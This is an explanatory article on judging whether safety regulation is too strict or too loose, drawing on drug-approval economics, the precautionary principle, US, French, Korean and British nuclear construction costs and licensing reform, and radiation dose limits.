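# Is the regulation of nuclear, genetic and AI research adequate or excessive?

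## How to tell when safety rules are too strict or too loose

Nuclear power, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence can each do good and harm on a large scale, and governments regulate all three. They license reactors, cap workers' radiation exposure, attach safety conditions to research grants and require some AI companies to disclose how they manage the risks of their most capable models. Some critics say that nuclear safety rules have made a clean source of electricity needlessly expensive, or that rules on modified crops keep useful plants off the market for little gain in safety. Others say that the worst dangers, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, are covered only by weak or optional rules. Both complaints can be right, since they may apply to different technologies or to different parts of the same one.

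Much of the thinking about how to judge whether safety rules are too strict or too loose comes from the regulation of medicines, where researchers have decades of decisions to examine.

### The instruments

Governments have a handful of instruments, which differ in when they take effect and whom they reach.

- Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. New medicines and nuclear reactors both need this kind of approval.
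- Exposure limits cap how much of a hazard, such as radiation, may reach a worker or a member of the public.
- Funding conditions are safety rules that bind only those who take government money. A laboratory that pays its own way can ignore them.
- Liability lets injured people sue afterwards. The company or doctor chooses the precautions and pays if they prove too few.
- Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive equipment, materials or knowledge to foreign buyers.
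- Mandatory disclosure obliges a company to report what it knows about a risk, and usually leaves it free to decide what to do about it.
- Voluntary codes are promises that an industry or profession makes about its own conduct. Outsiders can seldom enforce them.

Treaties stand a level above these. They bind states, which then have to pass laws of their own.

### The marginal test

Regulators usually choose how strict a rule should be, not whether to have one. Each further step tends to cost more and prevent less harm than the one before, because the cheap and effective precautions come first. Economists therefore apply a marginal test. A rule is too strict if its last step costs society more than the expected harm it prevents, and too loose if a further step would prevent more expected harm than it costs. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The costs include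 delay and products that nobody develops, as well as the money that companies spend on compliance.

The test requires comparing deaths with dollars. Policy analysts do this with the value of a statistical life, the total amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, per death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure, which the department updates for changes in prices and real incomes. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. Nuclear regulators similarly put a dollar value on radiation dose.

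In a hypothetical chemical industry, leaks from plants kill twenty people a year. The regulator is considering three steps, each added to the ones before it.

| Step | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented per year | Value at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and ventilation | $40 million | 10 | $142 million |
| Sealed storage tanks | $60 million | 6 | $85.2 million |
| A second containment wall | $50 million | 2 | $28.4 million |

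The regulator should require the first two and leave out the wall, which costs $25 million for each death it prevents. The package of three still seems worthwhile, because it costs $150 million and prevents eighteen deaths, a benefit valued at $255.6 million. Defenders and critics of the rule can therefore both cite accurate figures, but only the figures for the wall bear on whether the rule is too strict.

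A tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss, can change the result. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a release that kills 50,000 people, and that the second wall would halve that chance. The wall then prevents another 2.5 expected deaths a year, worth $35.5 million, which raises its total value to $63.9 million against a cost of $50 million. Leaving it out would now be under-regulation. But if the chance of such a release is only 1 in 100,000, the wall's value rises by only about $3.6 million, to about $32 million, which is less than its cost.

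The verdict changes when the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1 in 16,000. Thirty years without a disaster would give the regulator almost no evidence of whether the industry's risk is above or below that threshold, since such a record is more than 99% likely at either of the two probabilities. This problem is worst for dangerous new technologies, for which economists have built separate models.

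### Two errors and unequal blame

A regulator with the power to approve or refuse can allow something harmful or block something beneficial. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a US Senate subcommittee in 1973 that drug regulation always meant choosing between one set of deaths and suffering and another. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman explained why regulators get more blame for harm from drugs they approve than for harm from the lack of a drug. People injured by an approved drug can be identified, their families can testify, and a committee can trace the injury to a decision. A patient who dies for lack of a drug that arrived late, or that no company developed, usually never learns of the drug.

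Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, told Congress in 1974 that his staff could not find one hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. Hearings to criticise approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years, he said, that his staff had not tried to count them.

Regulators sometimes face the opposite pressure. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, pointed out in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups weigh in as a decision deadline approaches. His modelling suggested that doubling the penalty for a missed deadline could increase the size of the resulting error fourfold or more.

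The preference for visible victims does not always favour strict rules either. When nobody can say in advance whom a hazard will kill, this bias leads to too little protection. Seidman observed that society will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little, per life saved, on making mines safer.

### Peltzman's study and the replies

The classic evidence that safety rules can do more harm than good concerns a 1962 US law that tightened the licensing of medicines. Congress passed it after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. Previously, a manufacturer had to show that a drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within a fixed time. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

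In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) examined how the 1962 amendments to US drug law affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to the earlier years, relating new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The equation predicted about 41 a year for the later period, and he attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the amendments.

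Fewer new drugs would have been welcome if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman checked whether they were. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned better, but it barely did. Ratings by the American Medical Association's experts also suggested fairly little waste. He put the value that patients lost through missing drugs at $300–400 million a year, and the cost of weaker price competition at about $50 million. He put the savings on ineffective drugs at $100–150 million at the very most, and less than half of that once he allowed for doctors' learning. He concluded that, on balance, the amendments were like a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs.

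That article did not address safety. In a longer 1974 study, Peltzman estimated that delaying treatments for heart disease and cancer by two years could cause more than 100,000 deaths. Dale Gieringer, excerpted in the critics' compilation *Quotations*, argued in 1985 that FDA delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra strictness compared with foreign regulators prevented some 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The nearly sixfold range in his first estimate suggests how uncertain such numbers are, and Gieringer himself urged caution about them.

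The first replies, from the FDA and its allies in the Senate, were poor. The agency said that only important drugs mattered and that their number had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant fall. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked, which his method did not require him to do. Nelson had a better point when he denied that market demand measures medical worth, since doctors may prescribe badly. In 1974 the pharmacologist William Wardell, who had compared drugs on sale in Britain and America one by one, testified before another Senate hearing. The director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs conceded there that any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the standards in the law, but he still opposed repeal.

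Economists raised a more serious doubt about whether regulation had caused the decline. Peltzman had attributed to regulation everything that his equation could not explain. But companies and doctors might have grown warier of new drugs after thalidomide whatever the law said, toxicology was becoming more thorough and expensive, and the easy discoveries might have run out. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used Britain as a control, because its drug industry faced the same changes under lighter regulation. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Using assumptions chosen to understate the effect, they estimated that US regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise. Regulation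 therefore did considerable damage to innovation, but the data do not support blaming it for the entire decline.

Ariel Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, objected that most such studies ignore a benefit of regulation, which is that the FDA may raise the reward for developing a good drug by certifying its quality. Patients often cannot tell whether a drug worked, even after taking it. Without a certificate they trust, they discount every seller's claims, and the maker of a good drug cannot charge what it is worth. Economists call this a market for lemons, after an analysis of used cars. Katz offered the FDA's effect as a question for research and did not measure it. He also noted that approvals recovered to 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s, while the requirement to prove effectiveness was still in force.

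Carpenter makes a related argument in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021) that companies run rigorous trials because the FDA can keep them out of a profitable market. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, thought an optional seal of approval would be incentive enough, but nobody has tested that in a modern drug market.

### Ratchet and capture

The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. About 20,000 patients still received it, because companies could give experimental drugs to doctors with almost no supervision, and Seidman counts ten babies deformed as a result. Hooper and Henderson (2024) argue in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that myths about the agency's role led it to obstruct beneficial drugs for decades.

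Critics see a regulatory ratchet in such episodes, meaning that regulators tighten rules after accidents and seldom loosen them. The growth in one company's drug applications fits this pattern. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to market a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Regulation does not always tighten over time, so each case has to be checked. Carpenter told Conversations with Tyler that governments control prices and mergers less than they once did and have relaxed some environmental and drug rules. More recently, in February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that a single main clinical trial would normally be enough for approval. Former officials worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts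 react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

The usual explanation for rules that seem too loose is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because proof requires knowing what an independent agency would have done. Carpenter has shown mathematically that large, old companies can win quicker decisions from a regulator with no bias towards them, because it is less uncertain about them. In the 1970s, critics alleged capture when the FDA moved aside reviewers who were hostile to drug companies. A government inquiry found that the officials responsible had used improper methods, but concluded that they had acted on their own belief that approvals should be easier.

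Regulatory capture can also favour strict rules. Carpenter named the US nuclear regulator as a plausible case. When Cowen objected that hardly anyone can build a new plant, Carpenter replied that scarcity raises the price existing suppliers receive.

### Precaution and its critics

Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, which may be unknown for a new technology. Some people also object to the calculation on principle. Seidman quotes an FDA witness who told the Senate in 1973 that he had no way to price a human life or a baby's missing limbs.

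The main alternative is the precautionary principle, under which serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, contains a weak form. It states only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger forms put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity, as drug licensing does.

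The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including restriction, because restriction can also cause serious harm. A government that bans nuclear power may get more coal smoke, and one that holds back a drug leaves patients ill. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually the new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

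Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that few of them hold the version he attacks. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the principle to cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and realistically risk an outcome they could not accept if they choose another option. The philosopher Daniel Steel added a consistency requirement in 2015, under which a precaution is unjustified if the standard of evidence used to support it would also rule it out because of its side effects.

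These limits answer the objection that the precautionary principle is incoherent, and Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. The limits also mean that the principle applies to fewer cases. Gardiner's conditions fail when the cautious option could itself lead to catastrophe, as forgoing a source of low-carbon power might, and the regulator then has to go back to weighing one risk against another.

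### Strict in one part, absent in another

Regulation is seldom equally strict at every stage, though the discussion above treats strictness as a single quantity. American drug law is strict about approval and lenient afterwards. Once a drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for purposes that the FDA never reviewed. A surgeon may try a new technique without FDA approval, subject mainly to lawsuits and professional bodies. Seidman wrote that because the system is so blunt, critics will always be able to show both that patients lack useful drugs and that approved drugs are injuring people. More testing before approval would do little to protect patients from careless prescribing.

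In *Is policy keeping up with science and technology breakthroughs?*, an analysis for the British research charity Wellcome, Ignacio Vázquez describes researchers who redesign organisms as having to work through complicated rules that sometimes conflict. Researchers who grow organoids, small laboratory tissues that mimic human organs, face few specific rules and rely partly on older laws about human cells. Calling biology as a whole overregulated or underregulated would therefore be wrong about one of these groups.

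It helps to ask who can avoid a rule before asking how strict it is. A stricter funding condition, for example, adds to a university's burden but does not affect a private laboratory that runs the same experiment with its own money. Nuclear, genetic and AI research differ widely in who can avoid the rules.

| Technology | Main instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Licensing, with exposure limits | Companies that build and run reactors |
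| Genetic engineering in US laboratories | Funding conditions | Institutions that take federal money |
| Genetically modified crops | Licensing in most countries | Developers and sellers of the crops |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous (US) | Mainly funding conditions | Mainly laboratories with federal money |
| Synthetic DNA | Mainly voluntary codes | Suppliers that choose to screen orders |
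| Nuclear material and biological weapons | Treaties | States that have joined |
| Frontier AI models (US) | State disclosure laws and voluntary codes | Developers of the largest models |
| AI in the European Union | Disclosure and safety duties graded by risk | Companies that supply or use AI there |

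## How much of the cost of nuclear power plants comes from safety rules

Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so its rules apply to all of them. American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity to build, in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Construction accounts for 60 to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. Whether the rules are too strict therefore depends largely on how much they add to construction costs and how much harm they prevent.

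### How a reactor gets its licence

Under the older of two main procedures, a company needs two separate approvals.

1. The company applies for a construction permit. It submits a basic safety analysis, but the design need not be complete.
2. NRC staff review the plant's safety and its effects on the environment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts established by law, gives its own advice.
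3. The NRC holds a hearing, which the law requires even when nobody opposes the plant.
4. The NRC issues the permit, and the company builds the plant with NRC inspectors on site.
5. The company obtains an operating licence, for which it has to satisfy the NRC that the plant as built is safe.

A company could therefore spend years building a plant without knowing whether the NRC would accept the design. Under rules from 1989, a company can instead submit a complete design and receive a combined licence to build and operate the plant. The NRC can also certify a standard design in advance. As NRC's *Design Certification Renewal Application Review* explains, the agency certified the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in 1997, and later applicants can refer to that certificate.

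Although the combined licence solved one problem, it made changing an approved design harder, because any departure now needs further approval. Two projects used the licence to build the Westinghouse AP1000 reactor, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina. According to IFP, the reactor was hard to build as drawn, and each correction needed the extra approvals. The owners of VC Summer abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

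### How the requirements grew

In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, could not leave environmental issues out of its licensing hearings (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). Licensing stopped for two years while the commission rewrote its standards. Reactors completed under the new standards took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more, according to *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group.

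Safety requirements multiplied in the same years. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Engineers strengthened structures against earthquakes and separated main equipment from its backups, so that one fire or flood could not disable both. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, estimated that the decade's changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work.

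Some of these rules addressed dangers that plant designers had overlooked. Nobody had considered earthquakes in designing nuclear plants until a company proposed one at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. Later analysis showed that the danger was much more widespread than experts had thought. The same happened with tornadoes.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC suspended licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, which also applied to plants under construction. IFP puts the cost of the required changes at about 10% of labour and 15% of materials for a new plant. In a 2016 study, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs were already rising, so the accident does not explain the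 whole difference. But the gap suggests that the new safety equipment added less to costs than changing the requirements for half-built plants did.

Crews had to tear out finished work, and a change in one system forced changes in others. Paperwork slowed them further. At Diablo Canyon in California, components got in each other's way thousands of times, and each time workers had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. The owner could also identify the crew that installed each safety-related wire and the reel the wire came from.

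### Tracing the increase to its causes

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. It starts with the overnight costs (construction costs without interest) of 107 American plants. These costs more than doubled with each doubling of total US capacity, whereas official forecasts had assumed that each doubling of experience would cut them by 1 to 10%. Because a mixture of designs could have hidden some progress, the study also looks separately at the four standard designs that American companies had built most often. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest, although plants of the same design were never perfectly identical.

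The researchers then divided the cost of one common type of Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor had not changed. In 1988, the compilers of the underlying government database offered several explanations, including the spread of safety rules, designers' reactions to them, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. Regulation could therefore account for much of the 72% or little of it.

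To get further, the team modelled one structure in detail, the containment building. This is the airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails. The model calculates the cost per watt as a sum over the main materials:

C = Σ (V / Q) × (f·p + w / v)

V is the volume of the structure and Q is the plant's electrical output. The material fills a fraction f of that volume at price p, workers earn an hourly wage w, and each worker installs a volume v per hour. If v halves, labour costs double. Between 1976 and 1987, v fell by roughly 50% for concrete and by 40% for steel. Productivity also fell in American construction as a whole, but it fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island.

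Finally, the researchers assigned each change to a broader cause. They attributed about 30% of the increase in containment cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety-related interference with the work, meaning supervision and quality checks by the NRC and other safety staff. They attributed about another 30% to research and development, chiefly new designs, and the remaining 40% or so to what they call "worsening despite doing", in which morale, supplies or management deteriorate and experience doesn't make up for it.

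IFP cites the 30% figure as a minimum share of the increase in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the evidence for it covers one building over four decades. That building's direct costs made up only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The split also depends on judgement, because the researchers used patents, journal papers and surveys of workers to decide why work had slowed. A slow concrete pour, for example, could result from an inspector's demands or a missing tool.

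Regulation may also have contributed to other parts of the increase. The AP1000's steel shell is five times as thick as the older one, and this was the largest single reason for the increase after 1987. The study counts this as research and development because the shell is part of a new cooling system that works without operators, but safety was one aim of that design. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval, the NRC also made the company change the containment building to withstand an aircraft impact. Overnight costs also omit interest, which increases with any delay that regulators cause. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from 35% a decade earlier.

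### The dispute over regulation's share

The Breakthrough Institute considers regulation the main cause of rising costs. It argues that costs jumped after Calvert Cliffs and again after Three Mile Island, both times following major revisions of the rules. In its view, the rules raise costs more through the design of reactors than through paperwork. The EPR, a recent French design, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. It needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as earlier reactors, so even with practice it could not be built as cheaply as they were.

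IFP also blames regulation for high costs, but mainly its instability and its demands for documentation. Quality control makes up an estimated 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of structural steel. Some nuclear-grade components cost fifty times as much as ordinary industrial ones, often because of the testing and records they require. Few manufacturers choose to qualify, so those that do face little competition.

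A rival explanation is poor management. In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, and fewer than 6 redoing work. Regulation could explain much of the rework but little of the waiting. At Vogtle and VC Summer, prefabricated modules arrived late and out of specification, and one contractor at Vogtle was unprepared for nuclear work. Crews there installed concrete at an eighth to a thirteenth of the rate that industry guidelines assumed. The United States had built almost no nuclear plants for decades, and companies had lost the skills. Brown, a scholar whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (2026), argues that inconsistent political support from one administration to the next is one reason the country lacks the laws and physical infrastructure to adopt advanced reactor designs efficiently.

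Early prices also make the increase in costs look steeper than it was. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* describes how manufacturers sold the first large plants at a fixed price and lost money on them. Electricity companies mistook those prices for the true cost.

Some supporters of nuclear power who see little need to loosen the rules say the main problem was that American companies never settled on a standard design. The Breakthrough Institute replies that two firms built most American reactors, using two basic designs, while France built several series of its own and South Korea imported three different designs before developing one. It concedes that standardisation helps, and that American electricity companies had little reason to resist rising costs because they could pass them on to customers.

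### South Korea and France as a test

Strict safety rules do not make reactors unaffordable everywhere, since some well-regulated countries have built them cheaply. France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000 at much lower cost than the United States, and on average 2.6 years faster. Costs there rose with each new series, but later plants within a series tended to be cheaper. The head of the state electricity company explained that engineers' brilliant ideas were filed for the next series and the current one was left unchanged. South Korea is the only country where construction costs seem to have fallen steadily. According to the MIT Climate Portal, China, South Korea, India and Russia now consistently build reactors for under $3,000 per kilowatt. Eash-Gates and colleagues reported an estimate of about $11,000 per kilowatt for the American plant Vogtle in 2020.

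The foreign cost figures may be unreliable. South Korea's own electricity company supplied that country's figures without an independent audit, and some experts doubt them because no other country shows such a decline in costs. Some experts also think the French figures are too low. Better evidence comes from Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, where a South Korean company built four reactors for a foreign customer. That project ran about 25% over budget, while Vogtle ran more than 100% over, and Barakah's fourth reactor cost half as much as its first.

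The gap is probably too large to be explained entirely by errors in the data. It suggests that serious safety regulation does not have to make reactors as expensive as Vogtle, particularly since every country has adopted the principle of keeping radiation as low as reasonably achievable. But it does not rule out American regulation as a cause of high costs. France and South Korea kept designs stable during construction, while the NRC often changed its requirements. The French and South Korean governments also owned or directed most of their nuclear industries. Costs also rose sharply at Flamanville, where France built a new design after a long pause and new requirements arrived while factories were making the large components.

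Safety rules therefore account for a substantial part of American construction costs, but nobody has measured their share for a whole plant. Even a large share would not prove over-regulation. The Breakthrough Institute argues that the rules added after Three Mile Island had small benefits, because the accident had no detectable effect on public health even without them. That is fair evidence about one accident, in which most of the radioactive material stayed inside the containment building. It is little evidence about the risk of a rare, worse accident, which many of the rules are meant to reduce.

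### The British review

In 2025 the British prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and names five problems.

- Several regulators oversee the same project, and none of them leads.
- Regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk.
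- The underlying laws put process ahead of results.
- Government departments are slow and indecisive.
- Companies that face little competition have weak reasons to cut costs or challenge a regulator.

Two of the review's case studies concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. In the first, the pool for spent fuel sat high in the building, as is normal for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a rule at Sizewell B, a British plant with a fundamentally different design, that a crane could lift a load no higher than 30 centimetres. They suggested alternatives, some of which would have increased the risk. One was a 230-metre ramp, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after both sides had spent a good deal of time and money on the argument.

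In the second case, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of two areas of the plant. The change was expensive and reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. According to the review, companies make such changes because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more. Another company passed up modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, because it assumed the regulator would dislike it, though the regulator said nobody had asked.

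Both reactor cases look like over-regulation, but the review gives no cost for either, and it withheld its supporting evidence so that people could speak openly. It does report that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new building.

The review also objects to the British legal rule that employers must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In practice, a nuclear company whose plant is near the upper limit of tolerable risk can refuse a measure only if it costs about ten times the benefit. By the marginal test, this leads to over-regulation unless the calculated benefit leaves out something important, such as the public's special dread of a nuclear accident.

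The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations and promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) to carry them out by the end of 2027. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the main safety regulator, became the single point of contact for large projects. Planned legislation would create a Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators, define "gross disproportion", and let the ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security. The government kept the legal radiation limits but ordered a review of how regulators apply much lower targets.

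*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises three objections. First, regulators with separate duties check one another, and a single decision-maker may miss what one of them would have caught. Second, treating caution as inefficiency changes the baseline for judging what is proportionate. Third, if ministers give a safety regulator economic goals, they may compromise its independence, which could also expose its decisions to legal challenge. The lawyers accept that the present system is confusing and slow. Their objections are stronger against the ONR's new duties than against the appointment of a lead regulator, which mainly spares companies from reconciling conflicting instructions.

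### When oversight was too weak

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, is a well-known American example of lax oversight. In 2001 the NRC worried that parts passing through the lids of reactor vessels were cracking at plants of this kind. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water. The lining held, but if it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company expense.

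A stricter licensing review of Davis-Besse would not have found the acid leak, which happened years after the plant was licensed, but an earlier inspection would have. The same agency could therefore require too much paperwork for a wire and too little inspection of a corroding vessel.

Since 2025, critics have worried about the NRC's independence from the White House. An executive order that February put independent agencies' rules under White House review, and in June President Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Trump also ordered the Energy Department to authorise test reactors outside the NRC's licensing. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Energy Department now has both roles for these reactors.

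Those authorisations can also influence commercial licences. Under Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025 to reform the NRC, the agency should not revisit risks that the Energy Department or the War Department (formerly the Defense Department) has already addressed. The NRC's resulting rule, completed in October 2026, is milder. It lets applicants use the earlier authorisation as evidence, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and account for differences in design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports the agency's assurance that it will evaluate each commercial project independently. How much protection this gives will depend on whether NRC staff feel free to disagree with another department's findings.

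Two further changes reduce outside scrutiny. In March 2026 the NRC revised its oversight of operating plants and expects to spend 38% fewer hours on routine inspections (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change reflected the industry's high level of safety. In November the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on novel designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, which an earlier schedule had listed as a rescission of the committee's functions. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General lists reforming while maintaining regulatory integrity among the agency's main challenges, but says a listing does not necessarily indicate a problem. The cut in inspections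 deserves the closest attention because inspection was the weak point at Davis-Besse.

### Where American reform stands

Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and decide on licences faster. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, welcomed the order in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) and said it had sought significant reform for over a decade.

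In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, its first new licensing framework since 1989. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of gas-cooled or molten-salt reactors had to request many exemptions. Part 53 applies to any reactor technology and lets designers use risk analysis to decide which safety measures they need. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half. Another rule removed the requirement that the presiding officer make environmental findings at mandatory hearings, so the NRC can hold those hearings earlier.

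Most of the rewrite is still pending. The largest piece is a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. The planned dates below come from *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours advanced reactors.

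| Pending rule | Proposed | Final rule planned |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | June 2026 | January 2027 |
| Licensing of microreactors and others of similar risk | May 2026 | January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | July 2026 | February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | July 2026 | February 2027 |
| Further changes to licensing, decommissioning and oversight | September 2026 | March 2027 |

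Faster reviews will help developers, but most of the increase in construction costs arose after the review, in engineering offices and on building sites. Another part of the order addresses this more directly by requiring the NRC to set a high threshold for changing requirements once construction has begun. The policy scholar Roger Pielke has suggested that Congress write such a limit into law, allowing the NRC to impose a safety-related design change on a plant under construction only after finding an imminent and substantial hazard. He estimates that this would save $680 to $1,130 per kilowatt, about 6 to 10% of the 2020 estimate for Vogtle. However, a less urgent flaw, such as an underestimated earthquake risk, might then remain in the finished plant, where correcting it could cost far more.

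## How low a radiation dose regulators require

Some of the requirements that make nuclear plants expensive, such as the filters on the British reactor design, reduce radiation doses that are already small. Whether these requirements are worth the money depends on how much harm a small dose does, which scientists have found very hard to measure, and on how much society should pay to avoid that harm.

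### Doses and natural background

The sievert (Sv) is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the different biological effects of different kinds of radiation. Everyday doses are usually a few millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. American regulators use an older unit, the rem. One rem is 10 mSv, so 1 mSv is 100 millirem (mrem).

Everybody receives some radiation from rocks, radon gas, outer space and medical scans. The table compares these doses with those that regulators allow. The British figures come from Fingleton's review, and the American ones from McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*.

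| Dose | mSv | mrem |
|---|---|---|
| British target for people outside a nuclear site, per year | 0.02 | 2 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 8 |
| One chest X-ray | 0.1 | 10 |
| Legal limit for the public in both countries, per year | 1 | 100 |
| Average in Britain from all sources, per year | 2.7 | 270 |
| Average in Cornwall, where radon levels are high, per year | 8.3 | 830 |
| British legal limit for workers, per year | 20 | 2,000 |
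| American legal limit for workers, per year | 50 | 5,000 |

The legal limits cover only the dose from regulated activities. They leave out natural background and a patient's own medical treatment.

### The linear no-threshold model

Large doses cause burns and radiation sickness, but only above a threshold, so a regulator can prevent these injuries by setting a limit below it. Cancer is harder to regulate. Radiation raises the chance of getting it, and nobody has found a dose below which the increase stops. Most regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe:

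Added risk of fatal cancer = 5% × dose in sieverts

A dose of 1 mSv thus adds 1 in 20,000 to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. The expected number of deaths depends only on the total dose, however it is divided among people. The model predicts one death whether 20,000 people receive 1 mSv each or 1,000 people receive 20 mSv each.

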